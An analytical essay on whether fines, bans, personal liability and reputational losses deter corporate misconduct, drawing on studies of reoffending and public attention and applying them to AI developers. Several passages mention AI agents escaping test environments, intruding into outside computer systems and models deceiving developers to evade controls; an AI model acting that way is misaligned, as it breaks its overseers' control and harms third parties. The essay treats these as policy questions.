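In 2009 The Times of London wrote that firms saw the Financial Services Authority's fines as "a footling expense". *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) argues more generally that misconduct often stays profitable after the fine, and that a company will then pay its managers in ways that keep the misconduct going.

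In the model, a manager divides a company's resources between a beneficial activity and a harmful one. The manager gets a share of the profits, which shareholders set to maximize their own earnings. In the main example, the company makes a profit of 4 if it does nothing harmful and 5 if it puts 36% of its resources into the harmful activity. That extra profit of 1 comes with a harm to society of 9, which the company doesn't bear.

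Suppose the government now imposes a fine that takes about 13% of the profit from the harmful activity. If the manager's share of the profits stays at 0.40%, he does less of the activity and the harm falls from 9 to 7.65. But the fine also makes his share worth less, so he puts in less effort overall. Shareholders respond by raising his share to 0.42%, and the harm rises to 8.17, which undoes nearly two-fifths of the fine's benefit. They are only trying to get him to work harder, and need not want the harm or even think about it. In this example, a fine proportional to the proceeds ends the misconduct only if it takes all the proceeds.

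The fine must be larger still if the company might escape detection. Admati and colleagues cite an estimate that only a third of frauds at large public companies are detected. At that rate, a fine would have to be three times the gain just to make misconduct break even on average.

Stricter rules can also backfire when the fine is small. Suppose a company pays a fixed fine of 0.25 if the harmful activity takes up more than 20% of its resources. Staying within the limit costs it only 0.08 in profit, so it obeys. If the government tightens the limit to 5% but leaves the fine unchanged, obeying costs 0.43, which is more than the fine. The company therefore goes back to 36% and pays, and the harm rises from 6.7 to 9. A demanding safety rule with a maximum fine of $1 million could have the same effect on an AI developer, which might find it cheaper to pay than to slow down.

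In the model, offering lower fines to companies that agree to closer monitoring can also increase harm. In one example, a voluntary compliance programme raises the chance of detection in each period from 40% to 60% in exchange for 40% off the fine. Expected harm rises from 7.1 to 8.7, because the discount makes it worthwhile for the company to do more damage before getting caught. If the government requires the same programme without a discount, expected harm falls to 5.1. If the fine is lower to begin with, however, the voluntary programme reduces harm even with the discount.

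All these numbers are invented, and Admati and colleagues assume that the law is too weak to make misconduct unprofitable. They show what may happen when the law is that weak, but not how often it is. The model also leaves out any loss of trust, so it is a reasonable guide to companies that harm outsiders but a poor one to companies that cheat their customers. For AI developers, the objection is strongest against the small fixed maximum penalties in California and New York. It is much weaker against a European fine of 3% of turnover, provided the Commission is willing to impose one that large.

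### Orders, bans and personal liability

A common reply is that courts and regulators can do more than impose financial penalties. They can order a company to change how it works, keep its product off the market, or penalize the people in charge. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

A ban can quickly become more expensive than a fine. If the developer with €20 billion in revenue earns a quarter of it in the EU, a ban there would cost it €5 billion of revenue a year. The lost revenue would equal the largest possible fine, €600 million, after about 44 days. The loss of profit would be smaller, because the developer would save the cost of serving EU users, but some of those users might move to a rival and never return.

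Italy has used both an order and a fine against OpenAI. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and giving people more information about their data and more control over it. Italy fined the company €15 million some 20 months after the order. One case can't prove much, but the order led to specific changes within weeks.

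A ban also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Admati and colleagues say that governments already hold back on large fines because they worry about employees, customers and others who depend on the company. Governments would probably worry even more about switching off a model that hospitals and schools rely on. If a developer expects that hesitation, the threat of a ban will not deter it much. A ban also comes after the harm, which may be too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

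Penalizing managers avoids much of this collateral damage, since the company can carry on without them. In Admati and colleagues' model, offsetting a large personal fine by giving the manager a bigger share of the profits would be very expensive for shareholders. Promising to pay the fine for him would cost them less. Such promises are common. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has agreed to cover its directors and executive officers as far as Delaware law allows. That law excludes deliberate crimes, but according to Admati and colleagues the exclusion applies only after a final judgment that nobody can appeal, and cases rarely get that far.

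Nobody can serve a prison sentence on a manager's behalf, however, and Admati and colleagues think criminal liability for leaders is perhaps the strongest deterrent available. They concede that prosecutors seldom use it and often fail when they do, because it is hard to show who was responsible in a large company. Showing this may be even harder at an AI developer. When an agent leaves its test environment without instructions, it may be that nobody intended the break-in, and a prosecutor would probably have to rely on what particular executives knew beforehand. Such a case would need evidence like the messages in which OpenAI employees warned top executives about poor monitoring.

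## The case that legal proceedings make reputational sanctions work

A customer deciding whether to stay with a company needs evidence of what its executives knew, just as a prosecutor does. When a company fails, the people who deal with it usually learn quickly what happened, but not how. Shapira (2014), in *A Reputational Theory of Corporate Law*, argues that they can't react sensibly without knowing how. The company is probably still safe to deal with if one junior employee made a mistake, but the same thing will probably happen again if nobody was checking anyone's work.

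Investors seem to care why something went wrong. Shapira cites a 1989 study of air crashes by Mitchell and Maloney, in which an airline's shares fell sharply when the Wall Street Journal blamed an internal cause such as poor maintenance, but did not fall when it blamed an external cause such as unexpected weather. But newspapers are inconsistent in reporting how things went wrong. Shapira also cites research on accounting scandals which found that large, well-known companies got more bad press for smaller irregularities.

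Courts can compel a company to hand over its internal emails, which reporters usually can't. Shapira therefore compares legal proceedings to a second opinion from a doctor. Lawsuits rarely break the news of misconduct. In one large database of financial misconduct, the filing of a lawsuit did so in only 6.4% of cases, and on average it came 150 days after the news. Legal proceedings mainly help by showing who knew what, and when. The prospect of a lawsuit may also make a company more careful about denying an accusation, because its emails could later prove that it lied.

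Shapira's main example is a lawsuit against Disney. The company hired Michael Ovitz, a Hollywood agent, as its president in 1995 and fired him about a year later with a severance package of about $140 million. By the time shareholders sued in 1997, the press had already made Disney a well-known example of bad management, and the shareholders' lawyers took much of their complaint from the newspapers. Through the case, reporters then got internal memos and sworn testimony, which showed, for example, that the board's hiring committee had not met before Disney announced the appointment.

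The 2005 judgment helped Disney. The judge criticised individuals but ruled in the company's favour, and he explained that it had hired a president in a hurry because the previous one had died in a helicopter crash and the chief executive had a heart condition. Editorials that had called the severance package an outrage now called it a reasonable business decision.

This is one famous case, and Shapira measured press coverage rather than whether anyone stopped dealing with Disney. The case still suggests that the documents and testimony matter at least as much as the verdict. It also shows that a court can reduce a reputational loss as well as increase it. That doesn't necessarily weaken deterrence, because a company has more reason to behave well if people can later tell that it did.

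A settlement can keep evidence from the public. Shapira argues that the SEC and large companies both prefer to settle quickly for a large sum and release few damaging facts, so counterparties learn little beyond the amount. Anthropic also settled with authors before a trial. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could reveal far more about what its executives knew, but only if the case goes on long enough for the evidence to become public.

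### How a fine changes what an offence reveals

Legal penalties may also affect how much people can infer from an offence. In Iacobucci's model, some companies can obey a rule more cheaply than others. Counterparties prefer those companies because they are also more likely to behave well where no rule applies. If the fine is tiny, even these companies find it worthwhile to break the rule, so an offence reveals little about the company that commits it.

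Suppose proper safety testing costs a well-run developer $45 million and a badly run one $80 million. A developer later earns $50 million in profit if customers know it is well run, $10 million if they know it is badly run, and $30 million if they can't tell. Without a fine, neither developer tests, because even the well-run one would be spending $45 million to avoid a reputational loss of only $20 million, the difference between $50 million and $30 million in later profit.

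With an expected fine of $30 million (the fine times the chance of having to pay it), the well-run developer tests, since it avoids the fine and gains at least $20 million in later profit. The badly run one still doesn't, because testing would save it only $70 million in fines and lost profit. Customers can now tell the two apart, so the one that skips the tests earns $10 million from them instead of $50 million. This $40 million reputational loss is twice what it was without the fine.

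If the expected fine rises to $70 million, both developers test, and customers once again can't tell them apart. The loss from skipping the tests falls back to $20 million, though this hardly matters if nobody skips them.

These results depend on there being only two kinds of company. Iacobucci also considers companies whose costs follow a bell curve. In that case, only a few exceptionally good companies obey the rule when the fine is very low, so they stand out. Raising the fine from that level at first makes the reputational loss smaller. The model therefore gives good reason to think that fines and reputational losses interact, but no general reason to expect a larger fine to increase the reputational loss.

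Armour and colleagues found that the size of British fines did not predict companies' reputational losses, which might seem to count against a link between the two. Iacobucci replies that they measured the fines companies paid, whereas his model concerns the fines companies expected when they decided to offend. His reply is fair, but it makes the model hard to test because nobody can observe those expectations directly.

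His argument for catching more offenders is more persuasive. A government could save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily, but if people learn of an offence only when the authorities punish it, a clean record would then mean very little. Suppose half of all developers are well run and only the other half break the rules. If the authorities catch 10% of offenders, a developer with a clean record has a 53% chance of being well run, barely above the 50% chance for developers overall. If they catch 80%, the chance is 83%.

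### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The strongest evidence that official publicity deters misconduct comes from American workplaces. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, adopted a common policy that its regional offices would issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared what happened after penalties just above and just below this threshold. Employers on either side had similar records and owed similar amounts, so any later difference probably came from the publicity. OSHA did not announce the threshold, so employers are unlikely to have manoeuvred to stay below it (Johnson, 2017 draft).

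After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

The size of the effect is uncertain because OSHA's offices didn't follow the rule strictly. Johnson's online appendix shows that crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near employers whose penalties had crossed it. To estimate the effect of an actual press release, Johnson scaled this up to 1.68 fewer violations, compared with an average of 2.3. Given the margin of error, the true fall could be as small as a fifth. But some effect is very likely, and it was still visible two to three years later.

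Employers seem to have improved because of pressure from their workers. *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that employers improved where unions were strong but not where unions were weak. Johnson's explanation is that workers with bargaining power could use the bad publicity from inspections to demand safer conditions.

Managers may also have read the press releases as a guide to what inspectors were looking for. Johnson tested this by separating violations of the rules named in a press release from all other violations. Both fell by 0.22 per inspection, which he takes as evidence against the idea. But violations of the named rules were less common to begin with, so they fell by 25% and the others by 15%. The gap could be chance, but it could also mean that some employers were simply preparing for an inspection.

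The study provides much less evidence about whether the named employer offends again. Later inspections of workplaces whose penalties had crossed the threshold found 1.4 fewer violations, compared with an average of about 2.5. But this result rests on fewer than 500 inspections, and it was no longer statistically significant when Johnson left out those prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents. Leaving them out matters because publicity might change who complains, and therefore which workplaces OSHA inspects.

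The people at risk were also the employers' own workers, who could make demands or quit, so the study gives little reason to expect that publicity would protect outsiders.

Publicity also depends on someone spreading it. Violations fell further in areas where the main newspaper was small and therefore more likely to report on a local employer. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson mentions a study by Jonas Heese and others that found corporate violations increased after local newspapers closed. He also repeats a story about a chief executive who told OSHA's former head that he didn't care about the agency's fines but dreaded a press release.

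### Whether a conviction adds anything

If people react to the information a case reveals, its official label may not matter. Alexander and Arlen's *Does Conviction Matter* makes this argument about American companies that admit to crimes. Prosecutors can insist on a guilty plea, or they can agree not to seek a conviction if the company keeps certain promises. Critics say these agreements deter less because they spare companies the stigma of a conviction.

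Alexander and Arlen reply that both kinds of deal usually contain an admission and a statement of facts, and can impose the same fines and reforms. A conviction would reduce trust in a company more only if it revealed a greater risk of further misconduct. They doubt that it does, because prosecutors choose between the two deals for other reasons, such as whether the company cooperated or whether a conviction would ruin it. Many companies also replace managers or accept an outside monitor as part of either deal, so a convicted company may be safer to do business with than it was before.

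Their argument is theoretical and assumes that the two deals disclose the same facts. It is still a good objection to the claim that a guilty plea in itself would make customers leave. It is a weaker objection to Shapira, who also thinks the evidence matters more than the verdict. Companies negotiate the statement of facts with prosecutors in both kinds of deal, so a trial might reveal things that neither deal would.

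The share prices of companies accused of false accounting raise a more serious doubt about how much legal proceedings add. They fell much further on the first bad news than when the authorities disclosed their proceedings, although the later fall was still large. Investors had evidently reached much of their judgment before they learned of the proceedings.

### When candour is punished

Alexander and Arlen also point out that a large reputational penalty can weaken deterrence, because it gives companies a reason not to reveal their own misconduct. This is a particular problem with AI developers, because often only they can see what their systems have done.

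Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has entered a stranger's computer system, and nobody else has noticed. Disclosing the intrusion would cost the developer $60 million in lost business. Staying silent would cost nothing unless the intrusion came to light, but the concealment would then raise the loss to $150 million. On average, silence is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below 40%. If public criticism of developers that disclose incidents raises the cost of disclosure to $90 million, that threshold rises to 60%.

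Customers can unintentionally make this worse if they compare developers by the number of incidents each has published, because they will avoid the developer that looks hardest for problems and reports them most fully. A developer could then improve its apparent record without concealing anything, by monitoring its agents less.

Criticism aimed at concealment encourages developers to disclose incidents. If getting caught hiding an incident cost $300 million instead of $150 million, and disclosure still cost $60 million, silence would be cheaper only when the chance of exposure was below 20%. Complaints like Albanese's about OpenAI's two-month delay give a developer a reason to disclose sooner, provided that critics are noticeably kinder to developers that do.

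American prosecutors have tried to solve the same problem with leniency. According to Alexander and Arlen, companies rarely reported hidden wrongdoing before prosecutors began to reward them for it, and more do so now because they expect to avoid a conviction. But companies can often get the same reward by cooperating after they are caught, so they have less reason to come forward before that.

### What AI laws make developers reveal

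Some AI laws now require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The EU AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay.

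The fine for staying silent may not change a developer's decision much. In the example above, adding California's maximum fine of $1 million to the $150 million loss lowers the break-even chance of exposure from 40% to 39.7%. The duty to report may matter more because it makes silence illegal, and a company's lawyers and staff may be less willing to go along with breaking the law.

California's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception would also have to happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

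The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that doesn't look may never have to report. Outside audits could help if the auditors could check the company's logs and monitoring. California requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, asks for independent evaluations of the riskiest models, with some exceptions. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. An evaluation of a model before release may also miss what its agents do later.

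Whistleblowers can make concealment riskier. California protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. If this raised the chance of exposure in the example from 30% to 50%, disclosure would cost less than concealment, whereas a $1 million fine would not be enough to change which costs less. But the Act protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to newspapers, and the public learned of the warnings about monitoring at OpenAI from the New York Times.

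Much of what developers report to officials under these laws is not public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its annual summaries, starting in 2027, will be anonymised. Developers may also remove trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they publish. In Europe, officials must protect confidential business information.

Secrecy makes it easier for developers to be honest with regulators, because they can report incidents without losing customers. But secrecy also prevents the public naming that seems to have worked in Johnson's study. A customer who reads that unnamed developers had a dozen serious incidents can't tell which ones to avoid. She may trust the whole industry less, including the developers that had no incidents.

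## Whether firms that have been punished offend again

The three views lead to different predictions about companies that have already been punished. If lost trust deters more than fines, companies should rarely repeat an offence that lost them customers. If only the law deters, companies that paid larger fines should reoffend less. If the effects of lost trust and legal penalties depend on each other, an official finding that explains what went wrong should prevent more repeat offences than a fine that explains little.

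Reoffending is common, though estimates vary. Davidson, Worrell and Lee (1994) found that 51% of companies accused of crimes in the 1970s were accused again in the 1980s. Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, counted American federal prosecutions of listed companies from 2001 to 2018, including cases settled without a conviction. Of 272 parent companies, 51 (18.7%) had been prosecuted more than once. Hunter (2023), in *Pinpointing Persistent Polluters*, found nearly the same share in England, where 528 of the 2,952 companies that the Environment Agency acted against between 2000 and 2016 (18%) had committed more than one offence.

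The gap between 51% and 18% probably comes more from what each study counted than from any change in companies' behavior, because accusations are more common than prosecutions. Companies in the later studies also had less time to reoffend. For example, a company first prosecuted in 2017 had only a year left before Lund and Sarin's data ended.

A second prosecution does not always mean that a company offended again after its first penalty. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012 for helping drug cartels launder money, and by the end of 2019 it had settled two more American cases, over currency fraud and clients' tax evasion. Lund and Sarin treat this as a sign that the first penalty failed to deter, but that follows only if the misconduct in the later cases took place after 2012, which the settlement dates don't show. In a 2023 working paper, Syrena Shirley estimates that a company's punishment comes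 two to four years after its misconduct ends.

A small minority of companies commits a large share of the offences. In Hunter's data, 528 repeat offenders committed half of the offences. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed corporate offending for at least five years, and several showed the same pattern. In one study of about 3,400 large American companies from 1996 to 2013, nearly 85% never or almost never offended, 12.5% offended occasionally, and 2.9% offended often. A penalty could therefore deter most companies and still leave a great deal of misconduct.

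### Why large companies reoffend more

In Hunter's data, the odds of reoffending were about three times as high for large companies as for small or medium-sized ones. If 15% of the smaller companies reoffended, about 35% of the large ones would. Lund and Sarin's repeat offenders were also much larger than the companies that were prosecuted only once.

Lund and Sarin suspect that fines barely hurt large companies. Repeat offenders paid an average of $256 million, compared with $122 million for one-time offenders, but their fines averaged only 0.22% of their assets, compared with 16.84% for one-time offenders. Relative to their size, companies also paid less for later offences than for their first. Lund and Sarin suggest that companies may get better at negotiating with prosecutors, or that prosecutors may feel unable to demand fines above a certain size. A fine of 16% of Volkswagen's assets,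 for example, would have been $81 billion.

The averages may exaggerate this gap. If four companies pay 1% of their assets and a fifth, which owns almost nothing, pays 80%, the average is 16.8%. A few small companies with ruinous fines could similarly raise the average for one-time offenders.

A large company also has more opportunities to break the law. Kluin and colleagues describe a study of American paper, oil and steel companies in which those with more facilities committed more environmental violations in total, but at a lower rate. Lund and Sarin accept that opportunity may explain part of their result, and that prosecutors may prefer famous targets. Large, well-known companies often have the most trust to lose, but their records are only weak evidence against the idea that a valuable name is enough to keep a company honest. A company with hundreds of sites could be more careful than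 its smaller rivals and still offend more often.

### Whether penalties change what a company does next

In Hunter's study of companies in England, neither receiving a fine for a first recorded offence nor the size of the fine made a visible difference to whether a company reoffended. About 59% of the companies received a fine for that offence, and most of the others received a caution.

This is weaker evidence against legal penalties than it looks, because the average fine was only £11,712. Polluters also seem to lose little trust, as Brady and colleagues found, so F and R in the deterrence condition were probably both small, and none of the three views would then predict much deterrence. The Environment Agency may also have reserved fines for the worst offenders, who were more likely to reoffend anyway. If so, fines could have reduced their reoffending to the level of companies that received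 a caution, and Hunter's comparison would show no effect.

Other research on pollution has produced mixed results. Hunter cites a Swedish study in which companies that paid larger fines were less likely to offend again, and an American one in which fines slightly improved compliance at first but may have worsened it in the long run. He also cites a German study by Almer and Goeschl (2010), which found that standing trial was one of the strongest deterrents, more important than the chance of conviction or the size of the fine. That fits the view that legal proceedings deter misconduct partly by revealing what happened, although managers may dread a trial for many other reasons.

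More serious legal penalties may be better at deterring repeat offending. Simpson and Koper (1992) followed 38 American corporations charged with serious antitrust violations, such as illegal agreements to restrict competition, between 1928 and 1981. Companies seemed less likely to reoffend after a guilty verdict, and after the law made such violations felonies rather than misdemeanors. But these results changed with the method of analysis, and a company's industry predicted reoffending much better than any punishment did. The sample is also too small to support a firm conclusion.

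Shirley tested whether a conviction deters companies more than a deferred prosecution, a settlement that avoids conviction. She compared American companies' conduct before and after their first settlement with prosecutors. After a deferred prosecution, companies were less likely to face another federal prosecution or an SEC case over their accounts. She found no such improvement after guilty pleas. If the stigma of a conviction were a strong deterrent, guilty pleas should have worked better, so the result supports Alexander and Arlen's doubts about whether the label of a conviction matters.

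Although companies with deferred prosecutions improved in some ways, they became more likely to break federal, state and local regulations. Shirley cites research by Gallo and others (2023), which found that companies required to accept an outside monitor committed fewer regulatory violations while the monitor was there and more after the monitor left. They may have behaved better mainly because someone was watching, in which case the penalty worked by raising the chance of exposure rather than by reforming the company.

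Shirley claims only an association, because prosecutors don't reveal how they choose between deferred prosecutions and guilty pleas. Companies accused of financial crimes got a deferred prosecution in 84% of cases, while guilty pleas were more common for environmental crimes. The companies that got deferred prosecutions may therefore have differed from those that pleaded guilty in ways that affected their later conduct.

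Wang, Ashton and Jaafar (2023), in *Financial statement fraud, recidivism and punishment*, studied false accounting by Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2019. Companies were less likely to reoffend after the national securities regulator fined or warned them, or after its regional offices ordered them to correct their behavior. They were more likely to reoffend after milder measures by a stock exchange, which consisted mainly of public criticism.

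Of these measures, public criticism comes closest to a purely reputational sanction, so the result seems to count against the view that lost trust deters best. But the exchanges use it for minor offences, which companies may repeat more readily. The companies may also have lost little business because of the criticism, in which case it was not much of a reputational sanction.

The finding that officially penalised companies reoffended less is harder to dismiss, because the regulator keeps fines and formal warnings for the worst offenders, which one would expect to reoffend more. The fines themselves are unlikely to explain the result, since the law at the time capped them at 600,000 yuan, or about $87,000. Managers may have feared that the regulator would suspend or revoke a licence, or that investors would lose trust after an official finding of fraud. If they feared the loss of trust, the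 result supports the view that legal and reputational sanctions work together, but the study can't show which fear mattered.

Baucus and Baucus (1997) came closest to asking whether a loss of business prevents the next offence. *Avoiding the Consequences of Repeated Misconduct* (Moore, Stuart and Pozner, 2010) reports their finding that companies performed worse after a first conviction, but that this apparently did not deter them from breaking the law again. Performance can decline for reasons other than lost trust, such as the cost of the case itself. Still, the finding is evidence against inferring deterrence from the size of a company's losses.

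Losing business might even encourage misconduct. Some of the studies that Kluin and colleagues reviewed found more offending among companies with poor results or prospects. A company that loses customers after a scandal may fall behind its rivals and so have more to gain from cutting corners. Its first punishment would then have raised G, the gain from the next offence in the deterrence condition.

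Changing a company's leadership may reduce repeat offending. Kluin and colleagues report that in a later study by Simpson and Koper (1997), companies committed fewer antitrust offences after a change of chief executive. The old chief executive may have tolerated the misconduct, or a board willing to replace its chief executive may also have been willing to make other changes.

### Whether a second exposure costs more than the first

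The deterrence condition does not settle whether a known offender has more or less to lose than a company with a clean record. Davidson, Worrell and Lee provide some evidence that it has more. They studied 535 announcements of corporate crime and found no significant share-price reaction overall, but shares fell significantly when the company had faced an earlier accusation.

That fall may only partly reflect a loss of trust, because investors may also have expected courts to punish a repeat offender more severely. Lund and Sarin found that repeat offenders paid less relative to their size, but their data come from a later period.

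Moore and colleagues hypothesize the opposite, that a repeated offence harms a company less than its first. They argue that people lower their expectations after the first offence, so the next one shocks them less. A company with a bad reputation would then have less reason to avoid further misconduct.

Both could be right, because the damage from an exposure depends on what people believed beforehand. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies are careless. In any year, a careless company has a 60% chance of being exposed and a careful one has a 10% chance. After a year, 60 careless companies and 90 careful ones have been exposed. A customer who knows only that a company is among these 150 should estimate a 40% chance (60 in 150) that it is careless.

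If the same 150 companies go through another year, 36 of the careless ones and 9 of the careful ones will have a second exposure. The chance that a company with two exposures is careless is therefore 36 in 45, or 80%. After a third exposure it is 96%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the new belief after an exposure as

new belief = 0.6b / (0.6b + 0.1(1 − b))

where b is the earlier belief that the company is careless.

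The first exposure raises people's belief that the company is careless by 30 percentage points, the second by 40 and the third by only 16. If the company loses business in proportion to the change in belief, the second exposure does the most damage, as Davidson, Worrell and Lee's result suggests, and the third does the least, as Moore and colleagues would expect. Losses shrink sooner if people already distrust the company. If they start out 40% sure that it is careless, the first exposure adds 40 points and the second only 16.

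Deterrence does not always weaken when the loss from each new exposure shrinks, because a company can also win back trust by staying out of trouble. In the example, a year without an exposure is evidence of care, because careful companies avoid exposure in 90% of years and careless ones in only 40%. The table shows how the belief that a company is careless would change after a year with an exposure and after a year without one.

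| Belief before the year | After an exposure | After a clean year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| 40% | 80% | 23% | 57 points |
| 80% | 96% | 64% | 32 points |
| 96% | 99% | 91% | 8 points |

A company that has been exposed twice has almost as much at stake as one with a clean record (32 points against 35), even though a third exposure would raise the belief that it is careless by only 16 points. It may therefore have a real incentive to behave even if its share price barely moves on news of another offence. After three exposures, it has little left to gain or lose.

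A company's reputation can also recover quickly. In the example, after one exposure and two clean years, the belief that the company is careless drops from 40% to about 12%, close to where it began. This drop comes from the clean years alone, and in practice the public also forgets. A company whose offences are years apart may therefore never be seen as a repeat offender.

The example leaves out the closer scrutiny that a company faces after its first exposure. Suppose this scrutiny raises the chance of a second exposure to 80% for a careless company and 30% for a careful one. Customers who allow for it should raise their estimate of the probability that the company is careless from 40% to 64%, rather than to 80%. A company that attributes its second exposure to closer scrutiny may therefore sometimes be right.

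### Why detected offences are a poor measure of deterrence

Extra scrutiny also distorts the studies of reoffending. As Kluin and colleagues point out, inspectors who find a serious violation often return to see whether the company has fixed it, and may find others while there. Suppose a company commits ten offences a year and inspectors detect 20% of them, so its record shows two. After a fine, it cuts its offences to five, but inspectors now detect 40%. Its record still shows two, so a researcher would conclude that the fine had no effect, although it had halved the number of offences. The same could happen at an AI developer that searches its agents' logs more thoroughly after a scandal.

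The result can depend on whether researchers compare a company with others or with its own past. Kluin and colleagues describe a workplace safety study by Simpson and Schell (2009) in which companies with earlier violations had more later violations than other companies. But when the researchers followed the same companies over time, violations fell. The companies could have improved after their punishment and still been worse than average. Inspectors may also have caught some companies in an unusually bad year, in which case their records would have improved without any punishment.

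Measured reoffending rates leave out offences that nobody detects. Admati and colleagues cite a detection rate of one third for corporate fraud. If the same share of repeat offences came to light, and each reoffender committed only one, a measured reoffending rate of 18% would mean a true rate of 54%. A punished company might also learn to hide its misconduct better, which would improve its record even if its conduct stayed the same.

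Other companies fail or leave the stock market before they can reoffend, as many did in Karpoff and colleagues' study of false accounting. If lost trust destroys a company, it prevents that company from offending again, but a study that follows only the survivors will miss this. Mergers and name changes cause similar problems. Hunter treated companies with different names as separate, even in the few cases where they had similar directors or addresses, so he may have missed some repeat offenders.

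Studies of reoffending can also miss deterrence because a penalty may mainly deter companies that never had to pay it. Hunter cites Shimshack and Ward (2005), who found that American fines for water pollution deterred other companies in the same state but had almost no additional effect on the companies that paid them. Comparing fined and unfined polluters would have shown little difference, because the fines had made both more careful.

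## How fast the public forgets corporate failures

A reputational loss can be very large at first and still be small overall if customers soon come back. Suppose a scandal costs a developer $100 million a month in lost profit at the start, and the monthly loss then halves at regular intervals. The total is

total loss = L × h / 0.693

where L is the monthly loss at the start, h is the half-life in months, and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. With a half-life of two months, the developer loses about $290 million. With a half-life of 24 months, it loses about $3.5 billion. Discounting later profit by 10% a year cuts the larger figure to about $2.7 billion and barely changes the smaller one.

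Whether lost trust deters misconduct can therefore depend on the half-life. The hypothetical developer that could gain $200 million by hiding a flaw would be deterred only if it expected exposure to cost it more than $385 million in business. If the loss starts at $100 million a month, it will exceed that total only if the half-life is longer than about 2.7 months. A manager who expects half of the lost business to return within two months would hide the flaw.

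Public attention to a scandal can fade faster or slower than the loss of business it causes. People may stop talking about the scandal long before they return to the company, for example because they have signed a contract with a rival. They may also keep complaining about the company while still buying from it.

### Talk and records

News of a scandal spreads largely through conversation, which soon moves on. Articles, court files and archives last much longer, though fewer people look at them. Researchers have modelled the two together. In their model, talk fades at a rate f and turns into records at a rate w, while records lose their audience at a slower rate s. If attention starts at 1, then after t years it is

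[(f − s) × e^(−(f + w)t) + w × e^(−st)] / (f + w − s)

The first term shrinks quickly and the second slowly, so attention drops steeply and then levels off. With f = 0.75, w = 0.05 and s = 0.05, attention falls to 48% of its starting level after one year, 14% after three, 7% after five and 4% after ten. A sixteenth of the talk turns into records, but those records account for half of the total attention the event receives. If lost business followed the same curve, the first year would account for only 28% of the total loss.

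This curve fits the decline in attention to scientific papers, patents, songs, films and athletes' biographies better than a curve with a single half-life. Recorded information becomes a larger source of attention than conversation after about six years for songs and 20 to 30 years for biographies. None of these data concern corporate misconduct, and the rates vary too much to apply one to a data breach or an oil spill.

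The public also seems to lose interest faster than it used to. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) found that a hashtag stayed among the 50 most used on Twitter for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013, but only 11.9 hours in 2016. Interest peaked at about the same level but rose and fell more steeply. Film ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit comments showed a similar acceleration.

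Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain this with a model in which topics compete for a limited amount of attention:

growth of a topic = r × current attention × (1 − boredom − competition)

Here r is the rate at which people copy one another by posting about the topic. Boredom increases with the amount of recent material they have seen on it, and competition increases with the attention other topics get. When people produce and read material faster, a topic gains and loses attention sooner. Boredom also fades, so an old topic can return.

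Wikipedia traffic and scientific citations barely sped up. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues suggest that popularity matters less in these two sources. People use both to look things up, so the public may now discuss a scandal for less time but still find the records of it as useful as before. But this study did not measure corporate misconduct either, and how long a hashtag stays at the top is weak evidence of whether a customer will renew a contract.

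### What drivers did after the BP oil spill

Purchases are better evidence of lost trust than hashtags. In April 2010 an explosion sank the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil leaked until July, and officials declared the well dead in September. In *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2014) compared BP petrol stations with stations in areas that had no BP station. They used prices from 5,526 American stations from January 2009 to December 2010, subtracting wholesale prices to allow for changes in fuel costs. Their sales data came from fleet cards, which businesses and public bodies give to their drivers. The table shows how BP stations did relative to the other stations, compared with before the spill.

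| Month in 2010 | Price (cents per gallon) | Fleet-card sales |
|---|---|---|
| May | −2.9 | −4.2% |
| June | −1.5 | −7.5% |
| July | −0.3 | −5.3% |
| August | −1.4 | −6.7% |
| September | +0.5 | −1.1% |
| October | −0.7 | −2.5% |
| November | +0.1 | −3.9% |
| December | −0.7 | −4.8% |

The fall in price was largest in May, at about 18% of a typical station's margin. Prices had mostly recovered by September. Sales had nearly recovered by then too, but they slipped again and were 4.8% down in December, when the data end. If fleet drivers were typical customers, BP stations earned about 21% less than usual from fuel in May and about 9% less in December.

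BP's own figures also suggest that sales recovered slowly. According to the trade publication CSP Daily News, a BP executive said sales of BP-branded fuel fell by 7% to 10% during the spill. They were still 3% to 5% below the previous year's level when he spoke, some time after BP had capped the well.

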